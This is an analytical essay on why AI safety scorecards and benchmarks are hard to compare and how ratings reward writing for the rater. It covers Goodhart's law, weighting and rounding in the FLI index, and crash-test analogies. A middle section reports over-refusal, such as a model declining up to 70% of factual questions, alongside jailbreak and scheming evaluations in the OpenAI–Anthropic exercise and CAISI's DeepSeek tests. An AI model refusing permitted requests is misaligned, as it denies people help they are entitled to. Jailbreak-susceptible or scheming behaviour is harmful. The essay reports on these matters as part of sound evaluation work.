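Safety scores don't rise with capability on every benchmark. Grok 4 was xAI's most advanced model at release, but it had the lowest HELM Safety score of the 2025 models in Stanford HAI's chart, below OLMo 2 32B, a much smaller open model. Stanford HAI also describes a comparison of 11 older models by Cecchini and colleagues, in which GPT-4 was the most accurate but the small Llama 2 7B was the best at avoiding toxic output. A rater would therefore have to check each benchmark separately for a correlation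 with capability. Such a correlation isn't always a fault, since a model may need to be quite capable to recognise a disguised request for a weapon.

Refusals create the opposite problem, because a model can look safe by being unhelpful. A model that refused everything would get a perfect score on AIR-Bench, the refusal test on which Mistral did badly. HELM Safety partly guards against this by including XSTest, which also checks whether models answer harmless questions that sound dangerous. OpenAI and Anthropic report unnecessary refusals in their 2026 cards. A scorecard that shows only refusals of harmful requests would reward a model that turned away a nurse asking about overdoses.

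Safety filters also complicate comparisons because they can raise a system's grade. AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry group MLCommons, covers 12 kinds of hazard and grades systems from "Poor" to "Excellent". According to Stanford HAI, three systems with external filters, including one based on Mistral Large, earned "Very Good", while their parent models earned "Good". A separate version of the test adds jailbreak attempts, and nearly every system did worse on it, some by a full grade or more. MLCommons identified the systems in that version only by number, so raters cannot use it to compare companies.

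### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

In summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's public models. OpenAI (2025) published its results in August as *Findings from a pilot Anthropic–OpenAI alignment evaluation exercise*. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 alongside four of its own models: o3 and o4-mini, which reason before they answer, and GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which do not. Each company relaxed some of its external safeguards so that the other could finish its tests.

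| OpenAI's test | Result | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping a password secret | Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all had perfect scores | Too easy to separate them |
| Following the operator's instructions when a user pushes against them | Both Claude models slightly ahead of o3 | OpenAI's testers had found the prompts by attacking OpenAI's own models |
| Resisting jailbreaks | o3 and o4-mini slightly ahead of Claude; GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 well behind | The automatic grader made more mistakes on Claude's answers |
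| Answering factual questions without web access | Claude refused up to 70% of the time; o3 gave more right answers and more wrong ones | OpenAI's models normally have web access |
| Scheming in 13 invented scenarios, 100 runs each | Almost no difference between the companies | Researchers had designed most scenarios to catch OpenAI's smaller models |

OpenAI warned that these were not "apples-to-apples" comparisons, because it knew its own models better and had different access to Anthropic's. The reasons for caution in the table mostly support this warning. Claude may lead on following instructions only because the prompts targeted OpenAI's weaknesses. OpenAI's lead on jailbreaks mostly disappeared when staff read the answers. The grader tended to accept blunt refusals but fail more tactful ones. In one case, Sonnet 4 passed when it refused to help a landlord discriminate against tenants,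 while Opus 4 failed when it told the landlord how to screen tenants lawfully.

Reasoning models resisted jailbreaks better than the two older GPT models, by a margin too large for these errors to explain. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's tests also found reasoning models resistant and models such as GPT-4.1 easier to misuse. So the exercise showed differences between types of model more clearly than differences between the two companies.

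Results on factual questions depend heavily on the choice of measure. OpenAI found that o3 and the Claude models had roughly the same ratio of right to wrong answers on one of its two factual tests. Suppose each model is right half the time when it answers. Out of 100 questions, a model that refuses 70 gets 15 right and 15 wrong, while one that answers them all gets 50 right and 50 wrong. A scorecard row for "false statements" would therefore favour the Claude models, which refused more often, even though o3 was about as reliable when it answered.

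Claude also resisted some jailbreaks in less common languages, apparently because it didn't understand them. That kind of safety may disappear as a model's language skills improve.

Making the conditions equal for a fairer comparison of models also made the results a worse guide to products built on them. In another test, the models had to act as maths tutors without giving away the answer. OpenAI's models can take instructions through a separate "developer message", which Claude did not have, so OpenAI left it out of the comparison. With the message included, o3 resisted more than 98% of attempts to get the answer, and GPT-4.1 more than 75%. A business that builds a tutoring product on GPT-4.1 would have this protection.

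### Tests by government institutes

Government institutes can avoid some of these problems because they don't sell a competing model and can test several companies' models with the same methods. OpenAI said that the American and British institutes could be particularly useful in standardising this kind of exercise.

A month later, in September 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published one such comparison, which tested three models from DeepSeek and four from OpenAI and Anthropic. When CAISI used a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. A gap that large is unlikely to come from small differences in method. But CAISI ran DeepSeek's weights on its own servers, so the result shows what someone who downloads the model can get from it. It does not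 include the effect of any filters that DeepSeek adds to its app.

A government tester may still have an interest in the result. CAISI is part of the US Department of Commerce, which presented the comparison as proof of American leadership in AI. That is a reason to have another country's institute repeat the tests, though it doesn't make the figures wrong.

### Which results a rater can compare

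Whether a rater can put two results in the same row depends mainly on who ran the tests and what they tested.

| Comparison | Can a rater use it directly? |
|---|---|
| Two models that one company tested under the same conditions | Yes, but only to compare those models |
| Several companies' models, tested by one outside group in the same way | Yes, if all are bare models or all are finished products, and the gap is larger than the error |
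| One company's tests of its own and a rival's models | Only for large gaps, after checking whether the test favours either side |
| Each company's own score on a test with the same name | No, unless the version, tools, attempts, grader and safeguards match |
| One company's test of ability and another's test of safeguards | No, because a high score is worrying in the first and reassuring in the second |

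Prompt injection may be the easiest place to start. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had the best result so far on a benchmark from Gray Swan, a security-testing company. OpenAI also worked with Gray Swan to test Astra. If Gray Swan ran the same attacks on both companies' current models, with the same number of attempts and the same safeguards, a rater could compare the results directly. OpenAI's 99.79% can't be used in this comparison because it comes from OpenAI's own attacking program, which the company also uses to train its models to resist attacks.

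## How scores reward writing for the rater

Most raters publish their criteria, so companies can see what earns points. SaferAI's researchers also published a suggested improvement for each of their 780 scores. A company can use those suggestions to manage its risks better, but they are just as useful to one that only wants a higher score.

### Format conformance

Format conformance means matching the vocabulary, layout or procedure a rater looks for, whatever the underlying practice. Suppose an AI company called Maple has a safety policy that says its security team uses every new model to try to hack into test systems, and that it holds back any model that could help criminals do serious damage. The staff follow this policy. Maple's policy writer then reads SaferAI's criteria, which use terms such as "Key Risk Indicator", a measurable sign of how much risk a model poses, and "Key Control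 Indicator", a measurable sign of how well the safeguards work. The writer renames the hacking tests and the safeguards to match and arranges the policy under SaferAI's headings, but the staff still run the same tests and hold back the same models.

Maple's score could still rise a lot. Suppose it starts at SaferAI's median of 18%, all 65 criteria count equally, and the new wording raises 20 of them from 10% (a bare mention) to 50% (a moderate treatment). The total rises by 20 × 40 ÷ 65, or about 12 points, to 30%. Only Anthropic and OpenAI scored above 30%. SaferAI's researchers check each framework against a list of specific elements, so renaming alone would probably earn less. But a writer who has the list can make sure the policy mentions everything the company already does.

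Every sentence in Maple's new policy is true, but Maple has not become safer. That is harder to see when the additions have more substance. For example, SaferAI wants companies to state the most harm they will accept, so Maple might add a limit of $100 million in damage from cyberattacks.

| What Maple adds | What changed at Maple | What to call it |
|---|---|---|
| The words "Key Risk Indicator" for its existing tests | Nothing | Format conformance |
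| The $100 million limit, which staff already apply | Nothing, but outsiders know more | Disclosure |
| The $100 million limit, which staff adopted after reading the criteria | Decisions about which models to release | Real improvement |
| The $100 million limit, which nobody applies | Nothing, and outsiders are misled | Lying |

A rater who reads only the policy has to give the sentence about the $100 million limit the same score whether staff have applied the limit for years, adopted it last week or never heard of it. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that public ratings may encourage companies to make strong commitments mainly for the sake of their reputation.

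Companies that don't write for the rater can lose points they deserve. Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024) explain in *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* that the FMTI's 2024 edition gave a point only for explicit statements. A company had to say who owned the hardware that trained its model, even if it thought the answer too obvious to mention. The team had a good reason for this rule, since it meant anyone could rescore the companies and get the same results. But it also means two equally informative companies can get different scores because one knew to state the obvious.

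### What companies gained by writing to the FMTI

The FMTI's 2025 edition gives some idea of how many points are at stake. After the team scored all 13 companies, it sent each one its draft scores and invited a reply. Many companies responded with long e-mail exchanges and video meetings. According to Wan and colleagues, companies on average clarified, corrected or updated their answers on 18.9 criteria and gained 9.71 points. AI21 Labs gained the most, with 19 points.

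The average probably covers only seven companies, because 68 points divided by seven rounds to 9.71 and no whole number of points divided by 13 does. The paper does not list the seven. The companies had already chosen the models on which the team would score them, so most of the extra points presumably came from what they wrote about those models, not from changes to the models. The team also adjusted a few scores to keep its marking consistent. Some of the new text must have disclosed new information and some must have stated already public facts more clearly, but the published average combines the two.

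A larger gap separates the companies that wrote their own reports from those that left the writing to the FMTI team. Stanford CRFM (2025) lists the companies in each group.

| Who wrote the report | Scores out of 100 | Average |
|---|---|---|
| The company | IBM 95, Writer 72, AI21 Labs 66, Google 41, Amazon 39, OpenAI 35, Meta 31 | 54.1 |
| The FMTI team | Anthropic 46, DeepSeek 32, Alibaba 26, Mistral 18, Midjourney 14, xAI 14 | 25.0 |

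(One passage of the paper gives Anthropic 43 and Meta 28, but only 46 and 31 fit the published average for all 13 companies.)

Writing your own report probably explains part of the 29-point gap, though not necessarily all of it, since a company can reveal things that no outsider could have found, such as how it organises its staff. On 59% of the criteria about the data, computing power and other resources behind a model, only companies that wrote their own reports scored any points.

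But the companies chose whether to write a report, and the more open ones may have been more willing. All seven that wrote one had also taken part the year before. To check for this self-selection, Wan and colleagues looked at six criteria that a company can meet only by making something public, such as its model weights or terms of use. The team could have found these without the companies' help. The companies that wrote reports still did better, averaging 4.6 out of six against 3.5 for the others, so they were probably more open to begin with.

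The kind of business matters too. IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs all sell mainly to other companies, which may demand more information than consumers do. Without those three, the average score for companies that wrote their own reports drops to 36.5, and the gap shrinks from 29 points to 11.5. Anthropic, which replied to its draft scores but did not write a report, scored higher than all four remaining companies that did. To measure the effect of self-reporting properly, the FMTI team could score every company first from public documents and then again after it submits a report.

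IBM's report is the closest thing in the FMTI data to Maple's rewrite. In 2025 the team gave companies an example of a satisfactory answer for each criterion, and almost all of IBM's answers copied the examples' formatting. IBM got the highest score in the index's history. But it also met six criteria that no other company met, and it reported that building its model cost about $10 million, including $4 million for processing data. Only one other company, Writer, disclosed its costs. Since IBM's answers contained real information, their formatting alone is no reason to distrust its score.

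### When the rater has helped to write the policy

G42 had a more direct way to learn what SaferAI wanted, because SaferAI had helped write G42's framework. Stelling and colleagues disclose this in two footnotes but don't say what SaferAI contributed. G42 came third in SaferAI's rating with 24%, ahead of Meta with 21% and Google DeepMind with 20%.

A suspicious reader might conclude that SaferAI graded its own advice. It took its criteria from an earlier paper on risk management whose lead author, Siméon Campos, also worked on the rating. If SaferAI gave G42 advice based on the same ideas, the framework would naturally contain what the criteria require.

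The same facts have an innocent explanation. SaferAI presumably believes its criteria describe good risk management, so it would recommend those practices to any company that asked. A company that takes expert advice may well end up with a better policy and deserve its higher score. G42's score is also low for a framework written to match SaferAI's criteria, since copying the best of its peers would have earned 51%.

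G42 came third because of its score on risk governance, which covers matters such as who makes decisions and who checks them. It scored 38%, and only Anthropic did better. On the average of the other three parts of the rating, G42 would have come fifth. Governance is also where companies could gain the most by adopting one another's practices. A company that combined the best practices of all twelve would score 75%, compared with a median of 20%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that this is because other industries already offer models to follow. An adviser could therefore do a lot to help a company both write about its governance and improve it.

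Another rater with different criteria could help settle the question, but the Future of Life Institute (FLI) does not grade G42, and it uses SaferAI's criteria for safety frameworks anyway. For now, the best check is to read the passages SaferAI published to support each of G42's scores.

### Points for answering the survey

FLI openly rewards companies for cooperating with it. One of its ten criteria for information sharing is whether the company filled in FLI's survey. The five companies that did so are the top five in the index.

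The criterion itself can explain very little of that. If the reviewers weighted the ten criteria equally and treated a completed survey as an A and a missing one as an F, answering would add 0.4 to the grade for information sharing and a sixth of that, about 0.07, to the overall score. That is enough to put Z.ai, which answered and scored 0.88, ahead of Alibaba Cloud, which did not answer and scored 0.87. A difference of 0.07 can't explain why Meta, at 1.32, scored higher than both.

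A company's survey answers probably matter more than the point it gets for answering. They give reviewers evidence they would not otherwise have, in words the company chooses. The Future of Life Institute's grading sheets describe the frameworks of both Anthropic and Meta as "published & substantially implemented", and attribute the entry for Anthropic to the company's survey response. OpenAI and Google DeepMind are listed as still implementing theirs. A company that describes its progress modestly could therefore look worse than one that describes its own generously.

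Again, the explanation may be innocent, since companies with good safety practices have more to report and less reason to avoid the questions. FLI also has a practical reason for the criterion. It needs the survey to learn about practices that companies rarely describe in public, and fewer companies might answer it without the criterion.

### Goodhart's law, reactivity and decoupling

The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975, writing about monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people try to use it for control. Once a scorecard awards points for detail, a detailed policy is no longer a sign of a careful company, because careless companies also have a reason to write one.

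Donald Campbell, an American psychologist, made a similar point in the 1970s but identified a second harm. He argued that the more people rely on a number to make decisions, the more they will be tempted to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the activity it is meant to monitor. One of his examples was a crackdown on crime that led police to record offences under less serious headings. In Maple's case, Goodhart's law describes the damage to the score, which no longer distinguishes careful companies from careless ones. Campbell's law also covers the damage to safety work if the safety team spends a month on the rater's paperwork instead of on testing.

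Bommasani and colleagues cite Goodhart's law in their list of limitations and accept that companies can game transparency. The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder documented such gaming in their research on rankings of American law schools. They call it "reactivity" when people change their behaviour because someone is measuring it. Schools could improve their ranking without making a false statement. Some moved applicants with weaker test scores into part-time programmes, whose students did not count towards the ranking at the time. Others spent scholarship money on applicants with high scores instead of those in need, or gave their own graduates temporary jobs so that they would count as employed.

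AI companies have had similar opportunities. In 2024 each company chose the model on which the FMTI would score it, and the team admitted that a company might pick its most transparent model instead of its most important one. There is no evidence that any did. Five large American developers (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) all scored between 31 and 46. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies may want to avoid an embarrassingly low score but see little benefit in a very high one. That is only a guess about their motives, but it is consistent with companies writing just enough to avoid criticism.

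A policy can differ for years from the work it describes, and reactivity does not explain how. John Meyer and Brian Rowan, two other American sociologists, offered an explanation in 1977. They argued that organisations adopt the formal rules and departments outsiders expect because they need to look legitimate. Those rules may not suit the daily work, so the organisation "decouples" the two and avoids close inspection of the gap. Schools were one of their main examples. A school would carefully document its teachers' qualifications and its timetable, but hardly anyone checked what happened in the classroom.

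Decoupling can happen without bad intent. A policy team may write a framework in good faith while the engineers, who have a release date to meet, never read it. A text-based scorecard does nothing to change this, because the policy team produces everything the rater sees. The rater would have to look at the engineers' records to find out whether they follow the framework.

### The side of the car that nobody tested

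Measured improvements can also be real but too narrow. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, rates how well cars protect people in crashes. In 2012 it introduced a test in which only the front corner on the driver's side hits a barrier. It chose that side because every car has a driver but not always a passenger. Thirteen carmakers then changed the structure of 97 vehicles, and almost three-quarters of them earned the top rating of "good", according to The Day's *IIHS considers adding front passenger protection ratings* (2016).

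The insurers later turned the test around. They took seven small SUVs that all had a good rating on the driver's side and crashed them at 40 miles per hour on the passenger's side. Only one performed well enough for a good rating, as IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) reports. Purdue Engineering's *Front-seat passengers in small SUVs face more injury risk than drivers* gives the result for each model:

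| Passenger-side result | Models |
|---|---|
| Good | Hyundai Tucson |
| Acceptable | Buick Encore, Honda CR-V, Mazda CX-5 |
| Marginal | Nissan Rogue, Subaru Forester |
| Poor | Toyota RAV4 |

Seven cars picked for their top marks on one test are likely to include some that do worse on another, so the table alone does not prove that carmakers neglected passengers. The Ford Escape is clearer evidence. Ford reinforced the driver's side but not the passenger's side for the 2017 model year, and the car's structure then deformed more than any other in its test group, according to The Truth About Cars' *Latest IIHS Crash Tests* (2018). A senior engineer at the institute said it had decided to rate the passenger's side as well because of disparities like this one.

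Not every carmaker behaved this way. The Truth About Cars' *IIHS Throws Another Hurdle at Automakers* (2017) reports that none of the midsize cars the institute tested in 2017 had a poor or marginal structure on the passenger's side. Small SUVs also did better once the passenger's side counted. In a later round, five of seven earned a good rating, according to Safe Home Alabama's *Good Ratings for Five Small SUVs in Passenger-Side Small Overlap Crash Test*.

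The carmakers did protect drivers better by using stronger structures. The driver-side rating misled only buyers who took it to describe the whole car. Readers can make the same mistake with any AI scorecard that leaves something out. For example, FLI does not grade how well companies protect their model weights, so a company that moved money from that protection to bug bounties might get a better grade even if its models became easier to steal.

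### When preparing for the test is the improvement

Sometimes the rater wants companies to write for it. The FMTI's average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, under the same 100 criteria. The main change was that the team asked companies to submit reports instead of searching for public information itself. Bommasani and colleagues found that the 14 companies each released new information on an average of 16.6 criteria, which added 14.2 points to the average score. The company Writer, for example, revealed that it had trained its model on 1,024 chips for 74 days, using 812 megawatt-hours of electricity. AI21 Labs published the first model card for its Jurassic-2 model, and the company's score rose by 50 points.

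The team had also scored AI21 Labs on Jurassic-2 in 2023, so the 50 points do not show that the company had built a safer model. But the FMTI measures openness, and the public did know more than before. The study had no comparison group, and companies can have several reasons for publishing information. Still, much of the information first appeared in reports the team had requested, so the request very likely prompted it.

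The effect varied between companies and did not always last. OpenAI made one new disclosure and gained one point. It named Microsoft Azure as the provider of its computing power in 2024 but named no provider in 2025. Eight of the 13 companies in the 2025 index disclosed how they protect their model weights, whereas Wang and colleagues had found nothing on this from 11 of 16 companies at the end of 2024. The two studies cover different companies and use different criteria, but Wan and colleagues say that some companies made new disclosures because of the index.

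A rating can improve products as well as documents. Bommasani and colleagues describe a 2017 audit that found three face recognition systems worked much less well for some groups than for others. A year later, the gaps in those three systems had narrowed considerably. Two systems outside the first audit still had gaps about as large as the original ones, which suggests that the audit caused the improvement. The auditors measured errors directly, so the companies could not have improved their results by rewriting a policy.

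When a company can meet a criterion only by doing the thing that matters, preparing for the criterion produces the improvement the rater wants. A company has to publish its energy use to get a point for publishing it, and a carmaker has to protect drivers to get a good driver-side rating. But a company can easily meet "has a bug bounty" with a bounty that excludes the model's behaviour, or "defines a Key Risk Indicator" by giving an old test a new name.

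Raters could look for the difference by keeping some criteria unpublished. Suppose a rater scores companies on 40 criteria of similar difficulty but publishes only 30 in advance. Maple and a second company, Willow, both rise from 20% to 50% on the published criteria. The rater then applies the other 10 criteria to each company's evidence from before and after the rise.

| | 30 published criteria | 10 unannounced criteria |
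|---|---|---|
| Maple | 20% → 50% | 20% → 22% |
| Willow | 20% → 50% | 20% → 45% |

Willow has apparently improved across the board, while Maple has improved almost only on the announced criteria. Maple may still have made real changes in the areas that were scored, as the carmakers did on the side of the car that counted toward the rating. If the unannounced criteria can also be met with text alone, a company can do well on them by hiring a good policy writer, so at least some should require test results or records of decisions. Companies can also fairly object to losing points on rules they have never seen. The rater could avoid this by leaving the ten criteria out of the grade and publishing them afterwards, but it would then need new ones for the next edition.

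## Turning many criteria into one grade

Anthropic's C+ sums up 37 criteria, and anyone who combines that many into one grade has to decide how much each should count. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), written with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre for people who rank countries, calls such weights "essentially value judgements". It doesn't conclude that composite scores are worthless, and raters can explain the weights they chose and test how much the ranking depends on them.

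### Who sets the weights

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) and SaferAI both use a weighted mean, *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ, where each *x* is the score for one domain or part and the weights *w* add up to 1. FLI gives its six domains equal weight, and SaferAI does the same for its four parts, but the two organizations differ in how they weight the criteria within each domain or part.

SaferAI weighted its 65 criteria according to its own view of what matters for managing risk, and published the weights. When a company can reach the same goal in two ways, Stelling and colleagues sometimes count only the one it does better, so a company with weak internal evaluations can still get full marks by commissioning good ones from outsiders.

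FLI leaves the weights to each reviewer. Suppose a company deserves an A (4.0) for outside testing and an F (0) for its own tests. A reviewer who gives outside testing three-quarters of the weight would award 3.0, a B, while one who gives it a quarter would award 1.0, a D. FLI would average the two and print a C, and readers couldn't tell that the reviewers agreed on every fact.

The Future of Life Institute defends this discretion because it lets experts emphasise what they consider most critical, but admits that it makes grading less consistent. Reviewers can also give little credit for a bug bounty that excludes the model's behaviour, which fixed weights don't allow. SaferAI's weights are no more objective than a reviewer's, but anyone who dislikes them can change them. Under the current weights, Anthropic leads OpenAI by 34% to 33%. It scores higher on risk treatment (41 to 38) and governance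 (49 to 35), and lower on risk identification (26 to 32) and risk analysis (21 to 28). If governance counted for 15% instead of 25%, and the other three parts shared the difference equally, OpenAI would lead by about 33.0 to 32.3.

Equal weighting is also a choice. FLI's existential safety domain has four criteria and its information sharing domain has ten. If a reviewer weights the criteria within each domain equally, an existential safety criterion such as publishing safety research counts for 1/24 (4.2%) of the overall score, while an information sharing criterion such as endorsing the statement on superintelligence counts for 1/60 (1.7%). If all 37 criteria counted equally, information sharing would be 27% of the score and existential safety 11%.

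Even then, a criterion's influence on the final grade depends on how much its scores vary, as well as on its weight. In *Ratings and rankings*, Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011) imagine a dean who gives publications, teaching and administration equal weight when she scores her staff. If the variance of the publication scores is seven times that of each of the others, and the three are unrelated, publications account for 78% of the variance in the final scores. (The paper prints 1.6% for each of the other two, but the correct figure is 11%, since the three shares must add up to 100%.) Something similar happens in the FLI index. No company got more than a D+ for existential safety, so based on the published letter grades, that domain can add at most 0.22 points to the difference between two companies' overall scores. Governance, where the grades run from F to B, can add up to 0.50.

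### Recalculating the FLI grades

FLI publishes a letter for each domain and a number for the overall score. Readers can turn the letters back into numbers (B+ is 3.3, B is 3.0, B- is 2.7, and so on down to 0.7 for D- and 0 for F) and average them.

| Company | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing | Average of letters | FLI's score |
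|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ | 2.55 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- | 2.10 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- | 1.95 | 2.01 |
| Meta | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ | 1.05 | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | F | C- | D- | F | F | D | 0.57 | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| xAI | D- | F | D | F | F | D | 0.45 | 0.65 |
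| DeepSeek | F | D- | F | F | F | D- | 0.23 | 0.47 |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F | F | D- | 0.12 | 0.33 |

FLI ranks Z.ai just ahead of Alibaba Cloud, but their letter grades by domain would put Alibaba Cloud first. The two companies have the same grade in five domains, and Alibaba Cloud has the higher one in governance.

The likely explanation is rounding. All nine of FLI's scores are higher than the average of the letters, which is what would happen if FLI rounded each domain score down to a letter but calculated the overall score from the unrounded numbers. It clearly rounds the overall scores down, since xAI's 0.65 is an F although it is much closer to a D-, and Anthropic's 2.66 is a C+ although it is closer to a B-. (In one passage FLI gives OpenAI's 2.28 as a C+, but its table has a C.)

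Rounding down hides the most at the bottom of the scale, because an F covers everything from 0 up to 0.7. If three reviewers gave a company F, F and D+, the average would be 0.43 and FLI would print an F. Alibaba has two Fs and Z.ai has three. Z.ai's overall score is 0.88, so its six domain scores must add up to about 5.3, but its letters add up to only 3.4. The three domains it passed could supply at most 0.9 of the missing 1.9 points, with each score at the top of its letter's range. The other point or so has to come from the Fs, so at least one reviewer must have given Z.ai a grade above F in a domain where its final grade was F.

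The letter grades fit any score from 0.57 to about 1.07 for Z.ai, and from 0.68 to about 1.12 for Alibaba, so there is no sign that FLI made a mistake. But a gap of 0.01 is very weak evidence of which company is safer. If four reviewers graded a domain and one of them lowered Z.ai from a D to a D-, its overall score would fall by 0.0125, which could be enough to put Alibaba ahead. FLI could let readers check the arithmetic by printing the domain scores as numbers.

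### When strengths make up for weaknesses

A weighted mean lets a high score in one domain offset a low score in another, which is called compensation. Anthropic's B+ for information sharing and D+ for existential safety average to 2.3, a C+. If its existential safety grade fell to an F, the company could restore its overall average by raising its governance grade from a B to an A+. Someone who mainly worries about losing control of advanced AI would not accept that trade.

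The OECD handbook gives a starker example. One country scores 21, 1, 1 and 1 on four indicators, and another scores 6 on all four. Both average 6, though life in the two countries would be very different. The handbook suggests a geometric mean as a compromise, which multiplies the scores instead of adding them:

*G* = *x*₁^*w*₁ × *x*₂^*w*₂ × … × *x*ₙ^*w*ₙ

With equal weights, the first country now gets 2.14 and the second still gets 6.

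A rater could also set a minimum requirement, much as a car fails its inspection if the brakes don't work, however good the lights are. In the strictest version, a company's overall grade is simply its lowest domain grade. Applied to FLI's letters, the three methods give these results:

| Company | Weighted mean | Geometric mean | Lowest domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.55 | 2.45 | D+ |
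| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.05 | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 1.95 | 1.87 | D |
| Meta | 1.05 | 0 | F |
| The other five | 0.12 to 0.68 | 0 | F |

The geometric mean hardly changes the top three, because none of them has a score near zero. The other six companies all get zero, because each has an F for existential safety and a single zero makes the whole mean zero. That result is too harsh, because an F may stand for an average well above zero. If Meta's F stood for an average of 0.3, its geometric mean would be 0.96. A rater using this method needs the unrounded scores and a scale on which the worst grade is above zero.

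The geometric mean does give companies more incentive to work on their weakest areas. Under FLI's method, Anthropic would gain 0.07 by going from a D+ to a C- in existential safety, its weakest area, and the same by going from a B+ to an A- in information sharing. Under a geometric mean, it would gain 0.11 from the first improvement and 0.05 from the second.

A minimum requirement is easier to explain, but the grades depend heavily on where the rater sets it. If a company needed at least a D in every domain to earn a C overall, the top three would keep their present grades. If it needed at least a C- in every domain, no company would earn a C overall. The strictest version also loses information, because Meta and Mistral both get an F although Meta did better in five of the six domains.

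None of these methods is right for every criterion. Outside testing and a bug bounty are partly substitutes, so it makes sense to let one offset the other, but openness about a model's instructions doesn't substitute for a plan to keep control of the model.

### When the weights do not matter

Some comparisons come out the same whatever weights a reader prefers. One company dominates another if it is at least as good in every domain and better in at least one. Its weighted mean is then higher for any set of positive weights, because the difference between the two companies,

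*w*₁(*x*₁ − *y*₁) + *w*₂(*x*₂ − *y*₂) + … + *w*ₙ(*x*ₙ − *y*ₙ),

contains no negative terms and at least one positive one.

In the published letter grades, Anthropic does at least as well as OpenAI on every criterion and better on at least one, and OpenAI compares the same way with Google DeepMind. A reader who cares mostly about governance and one who cares mostly about current harms should therefore rank these three companies in the same order. Of the 36 possible pairs of companies, 31 can be ordered this way.

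xAI and Z.ai cannot. xAI has the better letter in risk assessment (D- to F) and safety frameworks (D to D-), while Z.ai is well ahead on current harms (C- to F). Equal weights put Z.ai first by 0.57 to 0.45. But if risk assessment and safety frameworks each counted for 30% and the other four domains for 10% each, xAI would lead by 0.61 to 0.48. The OECD handbook also describes a method that counts how many comparisons each side wins and ignores the margins, and xAI would win that by two domains to one. FLI ranks Z.ai fifth and xAI seventh, which is reasonable for someone who cares about how models behave now, but someone more interested in whether a company tests for dangerous capabilities could fairly reverse them.

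The other four pairs whose order depends on the weights are Meta and Z.ai, Meta and Alibaba, xAI and Alibaba, and xAI and DeepSeek. In every case, the cause is the current harms domain. For example, Alibaba has a C- in current harms and Meta has a D-, but Meta is ahead in four of the other five domains, and both have an F in the fifth, existential safety. If those five domains shared the remaining weight equally, current harms would have to count for about 39% of the total before Alibaba overtook Meta.

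Rounding weakens some of these conclusions, because companies with the same letter can have different scores. Alibaba dominates Z.ai on the letters, yet Z.ai is ahead in the Future of Life Institute's own scores. All three leaders have a C+ for risk assessment, but the institute's text ranks OpenAI first in that domain, with Google DeepMind slightly behind. OpenAI must therefore have a small lead over Anthropic that the letters don't show, so Anthropic does not strictly dominate it. The lead is less than 0.4, since both scores fall within a C+. Even with a lead close to 0.4, risk assessment would need more than half of the total weight to put OpenAI first overall, if the other domains shared the rest equally.

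Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a higher letter grade than any of the other six companies in every domain, so neither rounding nor reweighting changes their place above those six.

### Testing how firm the ranking is

Sensitivity analysis means changing the choices behind a score and seeing how much the result changes. The OECD handbook demonstrates it on the Technology Achievement Index, which ranks countries by measures such as patents, internet use and schooling. South Korea ranks fifth of 23 countries with a simple average, second with one panel's weights instead of equal ones, and sixteenth with a geometric mean. Finland ranks first, second or third, depending on how the scores are combined.

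The handbook then varies all these choices at once in a Monte Carlo analysis, a computer simulation with many runs. Each run randomly picks a way to fill in missing data, a way to put the indicators on one scale, an indicator to leave out (or none), a formula, a weighting method, and one of 20 experts to supply the weights. Each country ends up with a range of plausible ranks.

Anyone can try a small version of this on FLI's letter grades by leaving out one domain at a time. The first four places never change. Leaving out current harms lifts xAI from seventh to fifth, ahead of Alibaba and Z.ai, and leaves DeepSeek tied with Mistral. Leaving out governance leaves Z.ai and Alibaba tied. Leaving out any of the other four domains doesn't change the order.

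This test assumes that the letters themselves are right. FLI prints its scores to two decimal places with no error range, so readers can't tell how far a different panel might have moved them. A rough calculation is possible with some invented figures. If *n* reviewers grade each of *d* domains, and their grades for a company typically differ by *s*, the standard error of the overall score is about

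*s* ÷ √(*n* × *d*)

With four reviewers, six domains and a typical spread of 0.7, the standard error is 0.14 for one company's grade and 0.20 for the gap between two. Statisticians usually want a gap of about twice its standard error, here 0.40, before they rule out chance. Anthropic's lead of 0.38 over OpenAI would fall just short of that, and OpenAI's lead of 0.27 over Google DeepMind well short, while Google DeepMind's lead of 0.69 over Meta would exceed it.

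The true error could be larger or smaller than this estimate. A reviewer who marks every company down doesn't affect the gaps between them, which makes the estimate too high. But the same reviewer may grade several domains and carry an opinion of a company from one to the next, which makes the estimate too low. Only FLI has the grades needed to calculate the true error. Keeping them confidential presumably helps reviewers to be frank, but FLI could publish the number of reviewers and the spread of grades for each domain without naming anyone. The OECD warns that people often misinterpret composite indexes because they can't see how the indexes were built.

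### Who does the grading

Axios pointed out that FLI has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several of its reviewers, including Stuart Russell, David Krueger and Tegan Maharaj, are researchers and advocates with similar concerns. Another reviewer, Sneha Revanur, founded and runs Encode, which campaigns for AI regulation. A panel of people who doubt that AI could cause a catastrophe would probably have given different grades, and might not have wanted an existential safety domain.

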